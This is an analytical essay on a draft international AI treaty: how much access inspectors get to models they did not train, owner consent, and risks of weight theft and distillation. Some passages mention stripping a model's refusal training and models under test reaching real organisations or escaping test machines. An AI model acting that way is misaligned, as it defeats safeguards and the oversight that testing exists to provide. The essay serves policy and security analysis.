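# Inspectors' access to AI models they did not train, and the consent of the model's owner

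## What an AI model is and what inspecting one can mean

Inspecting an AI model means examining it from outside the organisation that trained it, to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Some AI companies already invite outsiders to do this before a launch. An international agreement to limit AI would need much more inspection. Each state that signed would want evidence about its rivals' models, and the owners of those models would want to prevent inspectors from taking copies. No such agreement is in force, but anyone drafting one has to decide how much access inspectors may have to a model and whether its owner must agree first.

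### Weights, training and running

The kind of model behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the model as a layered network of simple processing nodes, in which each weight sets the strength of one connection between nodes. Software sets the weights during training, and nobody writes them by hand. The software feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the wanted one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for billions or trillions of examples. An engineer who opens the finished file sees numbers rather than instructions, and cannot tell by reading them what the model will do.

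Training has two main stages. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model its broad knowledge. Post-training is any further training, which developers use to make the model better at particular tasks and to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. It takes less computing power but a lot of human labour. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the same report.

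Running a finished model, called inference, takes much less computation than training it. A user sends an input, and the chips combine it with the weights to produce an output, leaving the weights unchanged. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips and software can do this, and can also train the model further. Inspectors face two complications. First, the public usually uses a system, meaning the model plus filters, tools and a chat window, so an inspector testing the system may not see a dangerous answer only because a filter blocked it. Second, a model's abilities are not fixed when pre-training ends, because much of the recent improvement in AI has come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer on each question.

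The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. Each operation is one elementary calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. A training run's size is the total number of these operations, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty that sets its limits in this unit. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress toward AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks because they think it could cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23, and would require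 approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. They estimate that sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach the monitoring threshold and two years to reach the ban. Some existing models are already above the ban threshold, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose training they put at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The United States and China would lead, and other states would join as Parties. An international inspectorate (the technical body) could test models trained within the limits, but states would get no access to models they did not train unless the owner granted it. No government has adopted the draft. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, and MIRI's *Summary* of the text outlines smaller steps that might lead the United States and China to such an agreement.

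### Why weights are harder to guard than missiles

Scher and colleagues estimate that a modern model has hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up about two terabytes, which fits on a consumer portable drive. Copying the file leaves the original unchanged, so nobody who examines the original afterwards can tell from it whether a second copy exists. A log may record the transfer, but only if someone set it up and the copier could not disable or edit it.

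Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The method worked for missiles, which are large and have to pass through a gate, but an AI model's weights could leave the same site through a network cable or on a drive in someone's pocket.

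Sources disagree about how much follows from this. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear inspection relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, but that no comparable method exists for catching a harmful AI outcome before it happens. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) calls AI development "fundamentally unverifiable", partly because weights are easy to copy. That goes too far, because training a leading model still takes buildings full of chips, which inspectors can visit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes such visits as possible today, though laborious and no substitute for continuous monitoring. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites the researcher Mauricio Baker's argument that verification might become about as manageable as it was for nuclear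 arms if it focuses on chips. But the same survey notes that the release of trained weights, which has no direct nuclear parallel, can undercut controls on hardware.

So inspectors may be able to count chips under a treaty, but they have much less hope of counting copies of a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping the weights inside one data centre from the start, under security that other states can check and that protects against the owner's own staff. An alternative is to encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can unlock them, though those chips may not be secure enough. Either measure has to be in place before anyone makes a stray copy, because no later search could give the same assurance.

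### Four degrees of access

An ideal inspection would reveal only whether the other side had complied, but real inspections reveal more. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adopts the political scientists Coe and Vaynman's argument that this is a main reason arms control treaties fail: if inspectors see too little, cheating goes unnoticed, and if they see too much, a state may prefer to pay for the arms race. Inspectors can have different degrees of access to an AI model, and four need separate names. From least to most access, they are reading reported results, query access, supervised access, and holding a copy.

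In the most distant form of inspection, the owner tests its own model and the inspector reads the results. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places a yes-or-no assurance at one end of the range of such reports, like the one OpenAI gave the nonprofit evaluator METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own. At the other end are full test transcripts. The owner risks little by giving a yes-or-no assurance, but transcripts can expose hazardous details about pathogens or weaknesses in the model's safeguards. The inspector depends on the owner's honesty and competence. For example, a company that reports only tests with the safeguards switched on will make its model look less dangerous than it is.

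Query access lets the inspector send inputs to the model and read its outputs, without seeing the weights. The owner can make this more revealing by supplying a version that has not been trained to refuse requests, by switching off the filters, or by showing the model's written reasoning. The inspector can test only a small sample of the possible inputs, so a failure to find a dangerous ability may just mean that the right input was not tried. Drawing out a model's full ability, by prompting, tools or further training, is called elicitation, and two teams with different skill at it can reach different conclusions about the same model. Query access also exposes the owner to distillation, in which developers train one model on the answers of a stronger one. An inspector allowed enough queries could do this for a rival.

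Under supervised access, the inspector may run the model, look inside it or train it further, but only on guarded machines from which no copy may leave. The inspector can see the intermediate numbers the model computes on its way to an answer and the probabilities it assigned to answers it did not give. Further training can test whether a model that refuses a task is able to do it. Charnock and colleagues argue that these methods can reveal dangerous capabilities that questions and answers miss. They also acknowledge that an evaluator may be able to work out parts of the model's architecture, its internal design, from output probabilities alone, and that fuller internal access may make it possible to reconstruct some layers or even weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that developers often treat architecture as highly sensitive. The owner must therefore guard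 the model file and also limit what inspectors take away in their notes and results.

An inspector who holds a copy of the model can do everything described so far, for as long as they like, with nobody watching. The owner has handed over the product of its whole training budget, cannot take it back, and has added one more place from which a thief could steal it. The inspector can also remove the model's refusal training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers did this to Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model from 2023, for under $200 of computing. Another team managed something similar on a closed model through the interface its owner provided for further training, so supervised access has this problem too, although the owner can shut the interface.

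Much of the literature instead classifies access by colour, and these categories do not quite match the four degrees. Black-box access means query access almost everywhere, but definitions of white-box access vary. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines it as possession of the weights along with the training data and the process that produced them, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) as access to the weights, architecture and internal activity. For Charnock and colleagues, it can be provided through an interface while the weights stay on the owner's servers. A white-box inspector therefore may or may not hold the model, which is the distinction that matters for a treaty that allows testing but forbids handing models over.

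### Who the inspectors are

The risks of giving inspectors access to a model depend on who the inspectors are. Officials of a rival state have the strongest motives both to look hard for cheating and to take secrets back to their government. Staff of a treaty body answer to all its members, so both motives are weaker but still present. Private evaluators, which are companies or nonprofits such as METR, do much of the outside testing of AI models today. They have the technical skill, but they can work only as far as the owner allows, and an evaluator that tests for several companies can unintentionally pass know-how from one to another.

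Past treaties offer some evidence on the first two kinds. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden keeps a database of arms control agreements, which several teams analyzed at an event in April 2026. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, counted 99 checking mechanisms in 31 agreements concluded between 1959 and 2015. In bilateral agreements, the states inspected each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms, or 95%. In multilateral agreements they did so under 53%, while a body set up by the treaty handled 26% and an existing outside body 21%. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found the same split in the same 99 mechanisms, though they count 33 treaties. They explain that mutual inspection is manageable for two states but hard to coordinate among hundreds. They add that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political.

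These percentages count mechanisms, not treaties or visits, so a detailed agreement counts for more than a brief one. Even among multilateral agreements, the states themselves did slightly more than half the inspecting. A mechanism may also never be used. Challenge mechanisms let a state demand a check on suspected cheating, and institutions hold 9 of the 13 in the data, but nobody has ever carried out a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

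Institutions did not bring tougher inspection either. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored the agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the depth of access and whether inspections start automatically. The top three were all treaties between Washington and Moscow: START I at 58.69, New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal, a multilateral agreement, came close at 48.82, but the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. The scores depend on weights the team chose, and it gave the independence of inspectors less weight than the depth of their access, which helps the bilateral treaties. Still, the team's explanation is believable: the two superpowers had equal reason and equal means to insist on intrusive checks.

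An AI treaty led by the United States and China and open to all other countries would belong partly to each tradition. In the MIRI draft, which borrows from both, American and Chinese inspectors approve the larger training runs on site, and the technical body tests the models. Advice drawn from the database is split in a similar way. Chennery and colleagues would start with governments overseeing AI companies under bilateral arrangements and build an international inspectorate over time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new inspectorate modelled on the one for chemical weapons.

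Neither count has a category for private evaluators, though a treaty body might struggle to do without them. Judging whether an AI model's ability is dangerous takes people who could build such models themselves, whereas a chemical inspector checks whether a substance is present. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million by their figures.

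## What the draft treaty text permits and forbids

The MIRI draft exists in two versions. The earlier one, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The later one is in a November 2025 report by Scher and colleagues. Their 2026 conference paper leaves out the articles and refers readers to the report for them, so the November text is still current. In the website version, a new agency to which all Parties belong does most of the inspecting. In the November version, the United States and China do most of it and the technical body coordinates. Article XIII, which governs the testing of models, is almost identical in both, but its effect depends on other articles that changed.

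### The consent rule

The first paragraph of Article XIII allows the technical body to require tests of models that come out of declared training within the treaty's limits, to learn whether those limits need to change. The second paragraph assigns the tests to the body's own officials, who run them at its facilities or at data centres already under monitoring. They may tell the Parties which tests they ran and give them a summary of the results. The same paragraph provides that "Parties will not gain access to AI models they did not train" unless the model owner grants it. The third paragraph lets the Director-General, who heads the technical body, release more detail in an emergency.

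The consent rule restricts states, and the technical body is not a Party, so an owner has no right to refuse the body's tests. Neither the owner nor its government has a say in which officials do the testing, although in a challenge inspection the inspected Party does have a say.

Scher and colleagues do not define "access". In its ordinary sense, the word covers query access, supervised access and holding a copy of a model, but not reading a summary of results. A state therefore may not even query a rival's model during a test without the owner's permission. An owner that opens a chatbot to the public has presumably granted query access to everyone, including foreign officials.

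Some governments may be able to block a test that a model's owner cannot refuse. In the November text, the United States and China are the first members of an Executive Council, and each can veto any decision of the technical body, including a demand to test a model. An American or Chinese company could therefore ask its government to block a test, but companies elsewhere have no government with a veto. In the version on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, the council has fifteen members and decides by majority, so no single state can block a test.

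### Access during training

The draft treaty gives inspectors access to training code and data before there is a finished model to test. Under Article IV(2), a Party must report every training run above 10^22 FLOP in its territory before the run starts, whether the state or a company conducts it. The report must include all the training code and data and an estimate of the computation. The technical body's staff review the data under supervision, either at the training site or through a secure channel, with a log of who looked at what and safeguards against copying. The body can refuse the run if its staff get too little access.

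Inspectors from the United States and China must also be physically present and approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, and either side can withhold approval or require changes. They may not take storage devices or data out of the building. During the run, the Party must give the technical body, on request, copies of the model saved during training (checkpoints), including the final model. The body can order a pause if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour.

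A checkpoint contains a full set of weights, so the technical body would hold a copy of the model. The ban on removing data does not prevent this, because the Party, not an inspector, delivers the checkpoint. Scher and colleagues leave the details of monitoring to an unwritten annex, so the text does not specify how the Party must send the copy, who guards it or when the body must delete it. MIRI's *Summary* mentions only "model data" at checkpoints, which could mean less than the full weights, but the treaty text is explicit about the final trained model.

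The state must hand over checkpoints, even when a company trained the model. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States applied to private firms through a 1998 act of Congress. An equivalent law for AI would have to require the company to deliver its checkpoint directly to the technical body. If the government collected the file first, it would gain access to a model it had not trained, which Article XIII forbids without the owner's consent.

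The table shows who may see what under the November text. "Other Parties" means states other than the United States, China and the state that reported the run.

| Material | Technical body | United States and China | Other Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code and data | Code and data in the report, with review under supervision | Inspectors check the code on site; Article X may entitle their governments to copies | No right to see them |
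| Monitoring records | Yes | Yes | No right to see them |
| Checkpoints and final model | Yes, on request | Only with the owner's consent under Article XIII, but perhaps without it under Article X | Only with the owner's consent |
| List of tests | Yes | Yes | If the technical body chooses |
| Detailed test results | Yes | Yes under Article X, though Article XIII mentions only a summary | Only if the Director-General releases them |
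| Summary of results | Yes | Yes | If the technical body chooses |

### One training run from report to summary

Suppose an American company wants to train a new model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP on 1,600 H100 chips. That is half the ban's threshold and fifty times the reporting threshold. The model has to be new because the same amount of further training on an older model would be five times the post-training limit. Parties must keep chips in declared facilities when a cluster exceeds a set size. The company's cluster is a hundred times that size, so the site is already monitored.

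The United States reports the run to the technical body. Under the website version, the run is approved if the agency does not respond within thirty days. The November text has no such deadline, so a Chinese inspector can block the run indefinitely by not signing. The United States could complain to the Executive Council, but the Council acts only by consensus and China is a member. American inspectors can block Chinese runs in the same way, which may keep both sides reasonable. A company in a third country needs both American and Chinese signatures, but its government cannot block American or Chinese runs in return.

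Once both inspectors sign, the training takes only days. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations, assuming eight-bit arithmetic and half the chips' maximum speed. At that rate, 1,600 chips would take 0.073 days. The company needs fifty times as many operations, so its run would take 3.65 days on 1,600 chips. Scher and colleagues call their assumptions realistic but optimistic. At a quarter of maximum speed, the company's run would take 7.3 days.

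A technical body that asks for one checkpoint a day would therefore receive three before training ends. It would have to test each within hours for a pause to make much difference, and a week-long evaluation would finish after the training did. Inspectors also have to confirm that the company stops on time, because if the chips kept running at full speed, the run would reach the 10^24 ban 7.3 days after it started.

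The technical body then receives the final model and tests it at its own facility or in a monitored data centre. Scher and colleagues suggest testing for dangerous abilities in particular fields and for unexpected behaviour. They also suggest that officials examine the training data for signs that the company was preparing the model for a dangerous task, such as automating AI research. Afterwards, the body may send the Parties a summary.

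If the results are alarming, the body can pause other runs of the same kind, and the Director-General can immediately lower the training thresholds for thirty days. But Articles IV and XIII give no one the power to take the finished model out of use. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their framework concentrates on training and that controls on running models would be more invasive. They rely on setting the thresholds low enough that a dangerous model never appears, so a late test result is much less useful than an early one.

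### Whether a checkpoint counts as information

In this example, the technical body ends up holding an American company's model, which China is not allowed to access without the company's consent. But Article X(4)(b) of the November text requires the technical body to give the United States and China "all information it receives or generates", without filtering or withholding any of it. If a checkpoint counts as information, the technical body must give China the model even if the company doesn't consent.

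The paragraph can reasonably be read that way. A checkpoint is a file of numbers that the technical body obtains as part of monitoring, and monitoring data is among the examples of what the body must share. This reading also fits the paragraph's purpose, which is to let the two governments verify compliance for themselves. A government that distrusted the body's tests would want to repeat them on the same model.

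The other examples count against this reading, because declarations, reports, inspection results and registers are records about AI activity, whereas a model is the thing under inspection. Article XIII also treats access to models and the security of sensitive information as separate matters. And if the United States and China could have any model the technical body received, the consent rule would protect their companies only from weaker states.

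In an appendix on how the world might work up to the treaty, Scher and colleagues describe an early stage in which the two governments would exchange confidential information every year about their most consequential AI systems, excluding model weights and algorithms. This exclusion suggests they did not intend Article X as a way to share weights. It also means they knew how to write such an exclusion and did not put one in Article X.

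Lawyers often resolve such conflicts by preferring the specific rule to the general one, but here both rules are specific, Article XIII about models and Article X about the two states that receive the information. Article XIII has the stronger claim because it deals with the exact thing in dispute, and its only exception, the owner's consent, would mean little if a much larger exception applied to the two leading AI powers. China could still argue that Article X exempts it and the United States from a rule meant for Parties in general. An owner should not have to rely on winning that argument, especially when the Executive Council that would settle the dispute consists of the two states that stand to gain. A sentence in Article X stating that "information" excludes model weights and any other access to a model would remove the doubt.

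That sentence would leave the test results exposed, because the technical body generates the detailed results and Article X lists inspection results. Article XIII permits the body to provide a summary, but it does not expressly forbid giving these two governments more. MIRI's *Summary* describes the details of tests as secret by default, but on this reading they would be secret only from the other Parties. A rival with enough full transcripts might also attempt distillation.

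The training code and data may be a larger leak. Both belong in the report that a Party files before a run, and Article X explicitly covers reports. Article IV(2)(f) separately requires the technical body to share information about declared runs with the United States and China. So an inspector may not take the data off site, but the technical body might have to send it to the inspector's government. The best counterargument is that the body does not "receive" data that its staff only look at on site.

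With the code and data from the example, a Chinese laboratory could repeat the run on its own 1,600 chips in under four days. This would produce a similar model that China could say its own side had trained, so the consent rule would not apply. The laboratory would have to declare the run and get an American inspector's signature, which is some protection. The list of approved techniques also limits what a rival could learn from the code, since a company may not use an unapproved method in a run of this size, but the data would be harder to replace.

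None of this arises in the website version. *Article X* on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website ends with challenge inspections and contains no duty to pass everything to two governments. It does contain a duty to protect commercial and state secrets, which Scher and colleagues kept in November alongside the new duty to share. Article IV on the website also requires the agency to keep information about declared runs to itself unless it finds a violation.

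The conflict therefore arose when MIRI's team moved the main responsibility for verification from a central agency to the United States and China. Scher and colleagues, who list leaks of sensitive information among the costs of their proposal, believe both countries will insist on reaching their own conclusions. Restoring the website's wording would protect owners better, but the two countries would have to rely on an agency's findings about each other's models, and they might not sign on those terms.

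### What the Director-General may release

Article XIII(3) may provide another way to gain access to a model. The Director-General may share "detailed information" with Parties or the public if he or she believes this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. This is a low standard, since the Director-General only has to believe that the release may be necessary. The owner gets no warning and has no right of appeal.

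Publishing a model's weights would hardly ever meet even this test, because if the model is dangerous, publication would give it to everyone who might misuse it. A release to a single state is easier to imagine. Suppose the technical body finds signs that a Chinese model behaves differently when it is being tested, the people best able to investigate work for the American government, and the Chinese owner refuses to give them access. A Director-General might then decide that the danger justified giving the United States a copy.

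The narrower reading is more natural. MIRI's *Summary* describes the paragraph as a power to release the details of test results. The precedent, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), also releases findings about nuclear programmes, not nuclear material. A note to *Article XIII* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies quotes the IAEA's statute, which bars staff from disclosing industrial secrets they learn in their work. Scher and colleagues observe that the IAEA still publishes regular, detailed reports.

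In the November text, the United States or China could veto a release, but a veto after publication would be useless. It would be safer to exclude weights from the paragraph and let the Director-General bring outside experts to the technical body's own facility. That would deal with the case of the Chinese model without creating another copy of the weights.

### Who owns a model, and who trained it

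A Party must ask the owner for permission to use a model unless the Party trained it. Scher and colleagues define twenty terms in Article II, but not "owner". They define a training run broadly, as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters (its weights and similar values), including fine-tuning, a common form of post-training.

The rule is unclear even in the ordinary case, because it is about states and companies train most leading models. Article IV distinguishes between a Party and the entities within its jurisdiction. If the same distinction applies in Article XIII, the American government did not train an American company's model and needs the company's consent, as any other state would. If a company's training counts as its government's, the rule does not protect the company from its own government. Negotiators could accept either reading, but companies would want to know which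 one applies.

Joint projects are harder. If a French company writes the code and supplies the data, while a company in the United Arab Emirates provides the chips and runs the training, both governments could say that their side trained the model. The companies' contract might name one of them as the owner, or make them co-owners without settling whether one can admit a third state over the other's objection.

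Anyone can already download an openly released model such as DeepSeek-V3, so the consent rule no longer protects the original. But a Brazilian company could post-train it on private medical records, using less than 10^23 FLOP, without releasing the result. DeepSeek would have done most of the training, though the Brazilian company's part made the new model valuable. Under the broad definition both of them trained it, and if a company's training counts as its state's, China could claim access to the Brazilian version without asking for consent.

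A state that stole a rival's weights could use the same argument. It could fine-tune them for a few hours, stay below 10^22 FLOP so that it had nothing to report, and then claim to be a Party that trained the model. Few judges would accept this claim, but a treaty should not leave room for it. Counting only training that starts from a lawfully obtained copy would block it. The Brazilian case needs a separate rule, perhaps that the latest lawful trainer controls the new version.

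The spying provisions make theft harder to deal with. Article II includes cyber capabilities among the "national technical means" that states may use to check on each other. Article X forbids Parties to interfere with those means or deliberately conceal things from them. A state caught copying weights from a rival's data centre might claim that it was verifying compliance and that the rival had no right to stop it. The rival could reply that such means must be consistent with international law, and that the consent rule forbids such access. However, states disagree about how far international law restricts cyber espionage, and the consent rule may not cover spying because it appears in a paragraph about official tests.

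### Models that the technical body has no power to test

Article XIII(1) lets the technical body demand tests of models from declared training or post-training within the limits of Article IV. That leaves out many of the models that would worry states most. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. The treaty would ban training new models with that much compute but let people keep using the existing ones. If an owner never post-trains an existing model, there is no declared training and the technical body cannot demand a test. The same is probably true if the owner's post-training stays below the reporting threshold, depending on whether "declared" also describes post-training.

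This does not fit the purpose that Scher and colleagues give in their notes. They want the technical body to keep up with progress in elicitation, because a new way of prompting might make an old AI perform much better on a critical test. The body would have to run the old AI to find that out. Under Article VII it may re-run computations that a data centre has declared, which could involve an older model, but only to confirm that the declaration was true. The body can update its testing methods by itself, but extending the tests to a new class of models would probably take an amendment. In the November version, an amendment requires agreement between the United States and China. In the website version, any single Party can block it.

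Small models are also exempt by design. Scher and colleagues consider models trained with about 10^22 FLOP harmless so far, but they want someone to watch whether better algorithms change that.

More strangely, the technical body has no right under Article XIII to test a model from a secret training run above the ban threshold, because such a model is not "within the limits of Article IV". A Party that discovers such a run must report and halt it. The Executive Council can then impose extra monitoring or make the violator give up chips, but Scher and colleagues do not say what happens to the model. Their list of measures is open-ended, so the Council could demand the weights for testing. That would require consensus, and if the violator were the United States or China, it could withhold its agreement.

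## Reasons to keep states from holding each other's models

Scher and colleagues do not explain why a state should need the owner's permission to access a model it did not train. Their notes on Article XIII give the purpose of the tests but do not discuss the consent rule. Elsewhere they allow less physical access to data centres that matter for national security, partly to make the agreement easier for governments to accept.

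RAND (2024), an American research organisation, found that nobody can undo a model leak, that whoever takes the model can use it without restriction, and that extra copies make theft easier. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, add that a model's weights can reveal trade secrets. Both works are about protecting companies from thieves, so we are inferring that the same concerns apply when one treaty member holds another's model. Two other reasons are inferences from the rest of the draft: handing models over would spread the abilities that the treaty is meant to contain, and states would refuse to join if they had to surrender their models.

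### Nobody can recall a copy

Under the draft treaty, a state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice, during which the other members oversee the removal or disabling of its large chip clusters. No similar step would work for a model the state had copied, because nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta, in 2023, and from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024.

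A state that left the treaty with a rival's model could probably still run it. The draft counts a cluster as large only if it exceeds sixteen H100 chips. Sixteen of these chips commonly have 1.28 terabytes of memory in total, at 80 gigabytes each, and a model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte if each weight is stored in a single byte. That setup would serve few users, but it would be enough for a government that wanted help with a cyberattack.

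Using a model also costs far less than training one. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and estimates that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. A state holding the weights would also need to know the model's architecture, though RAND thinks a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights.

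The new holder could also remove the model's safeguards, as in the Llama 2 experiment, or train it in a new speciality. If the further training stayed below the draft's reporting threshold, it would not break the treaty's limits or alert its inspectors. An owner who keeps the model and only answers another state's queries can at least cut off that state's access.

The draft's rules on chips suggest a further reason, which is that inspectors could not track a model the way they can track chips. Chip sales to states outside the treaty face a presumption of denial, for which Scher and colleagues cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on transferring nuclear weapons as a precedent. Sales between Parties, however, have a presumption of approval, so the draft does not object to members acquiring more computing power as long as inspectors can follow the chips to their new location.

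### More copies give thieves more chances

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and staff of leading AI companies, and compiled 38 ways of stealing a model's weights. Most have already worked against other computer systems. The 38 methods include bribery, eavesdropping, tampering with suppliers' equipment and armed break-ins. Another is to look for a copy with weaker protection. RAND points out that if such a copy exists, a thief can get the weights however well the owner guards the original.

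The risk of theft grows quickly with the number of places that hold a model. Suppose, for illustration, that each place has a 5% chance of losing the model to thieves in a given year, and that the risks are independent. With ten holders, the chance that at least one loses it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Real thieves would raise the risk by choosing the weakest site, although ten sites that share the same flaw would be less dangerous than ten that each have their own.

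RAND also defines five security levels according to which attackers a system should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login and access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers, with monitoring of all copies |
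| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network for weights that are not serving users |

In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to reach with existing products and said AI companies would probably need help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed a good deal about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers.

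Progress since then has mostly consisted of standards and proposals. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a standard for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to get American AI to that level. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders but not hostile states. *Security*, a talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, likewise describes the leading companies as unprotected if a state makes them a priority target. Both are outside judgements rather than audits, but they agree.

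A government that received a rival's model would have to guard it at least as well as the owner did, or third states would steal it from that government instead. The technical body has the same problem, which the consent rule does not address. The body may collect checkpoints from every monitored training run, so a single theft could expose the work of many competing companies. The draft says only that the body will "maintain robust security practices". Some of RAND's experts would let no more than a few dozen people handle the weights of a leading model, a limit that would be difficult for an inspectorate that hires from many countries and replaces its staff regularly.

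### Trade secrets can leak without the weights

Owners also want to protect the methods behind a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computation needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the computation needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year, so a company that is a year ahead in its methods can train an equally good model with about a third of the chips. Access to the weights can reveal some of those methods, which gives a company a reason to refuse a rival access even if the model is harmless.

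But keeping the weights from inspectors protects only part of this knowledge. A new training technique may be short enough to explain in a conversation or read off a screen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways such knowledge can leak, and the people they consulted rated recruiting informants and exploiting careless staff as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. The FAR.AI talk mentions a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design.

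Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it. An inspectorate could do this by having one team read the training code and another test the model. But a violation might be visible only to someone who saw both.

Someone with only query access can also take some of a model's value through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. In 2024, RAND's experts were unsure how well this would work as a form of theft. In February 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee that month. Both companies compete with the developers they accused and would benefit from tighter restrictions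 on them, so their figures need independent checking.

If Anthropic's numbers are right, the average account made fewer than 700 exchanges, so a limit on each account would not have stopped the campaign. A limit on the total number of questions in an inspection would be more useful. An evaluation with 10,000 questions would produce about 1/1,600 as much material as the campaign Anthropic described. Answers that include the model's full reasoning would be more useful to someone copying the model, so the owner and the inspectors would have to agree on the kind of output as well as the number of questions.

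### A model under test can reach the outside world

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that models under test had reached real organisations. A foreign government testing a copy in its own laboratory should expect the same problem, since it would know the model less well than the developer does and have less access to the people who built it. In a test of hacking ability, for example, the tester gives the model tools and a simulated target. If the machines are also connected to the internet, the model may attack someone real, and the victim might blame the country where the model was made.

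The draft does not say whether the machines used for official tests may be online. If a model escaped from one, the monitoring at data centres might not catch it, because that monitoring is mainly meant to find prohibited uses of chips, such as large training runs. An annex on testing should require an isolated network, which would make both escape and theft harder. But a government that already held a copy of the model could run it anywhere.

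### How American intelligence used the inspections in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy them, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM had few staff of its own, so governments lent it inspectors. The United States also lent it a U-2 spy plane, which photographed suspected sites.

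Iraq concealed a great deal, and did not admit until 1995 that it had made biological weapons. Inspectors suspected that the units protecting Saddam Hussein were also moving documents and equipment out of buildings shortly before visits. From 1996, inspection teams carried radio scanners into the country to listen to those units, with help from American, British and Israeli intelligence services. Inspectors could learn from the recordings that a convoy was leaving by the back gate, but a hostile government could also learn how the president's guards moved and communicated.

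During 1998 the United States took over more of the eavesdropping. Scott Ritter, a former American marine who had led the search for hidden material, resigned that August and later complained that the United States was using the operation for its own purposes. In March 1999 *The Washington Post* reported that American agencies had also hidden equipment in UNSCOM's radio network, which relayed pictures from its monitoring cameras, to intercept Iraqi military communications. The agencies had not told UNSCOM's leaders. American officials acknowledged helping UNSCOM to listen, but denied using the inspections to undermine the Iraqi government.

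The inspectors had already left by then, in December 1998, hours before American and British aircraft began four days of bombing. The targets included the security units that inspectors had been studying. Iraq never let UNSCOM back, and inspections did not resume for almost four years, until November 2002, under its successor, UNMOVIC. UNMOVIC put its inspectors on the UN payroll, and its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted on giving none in return.

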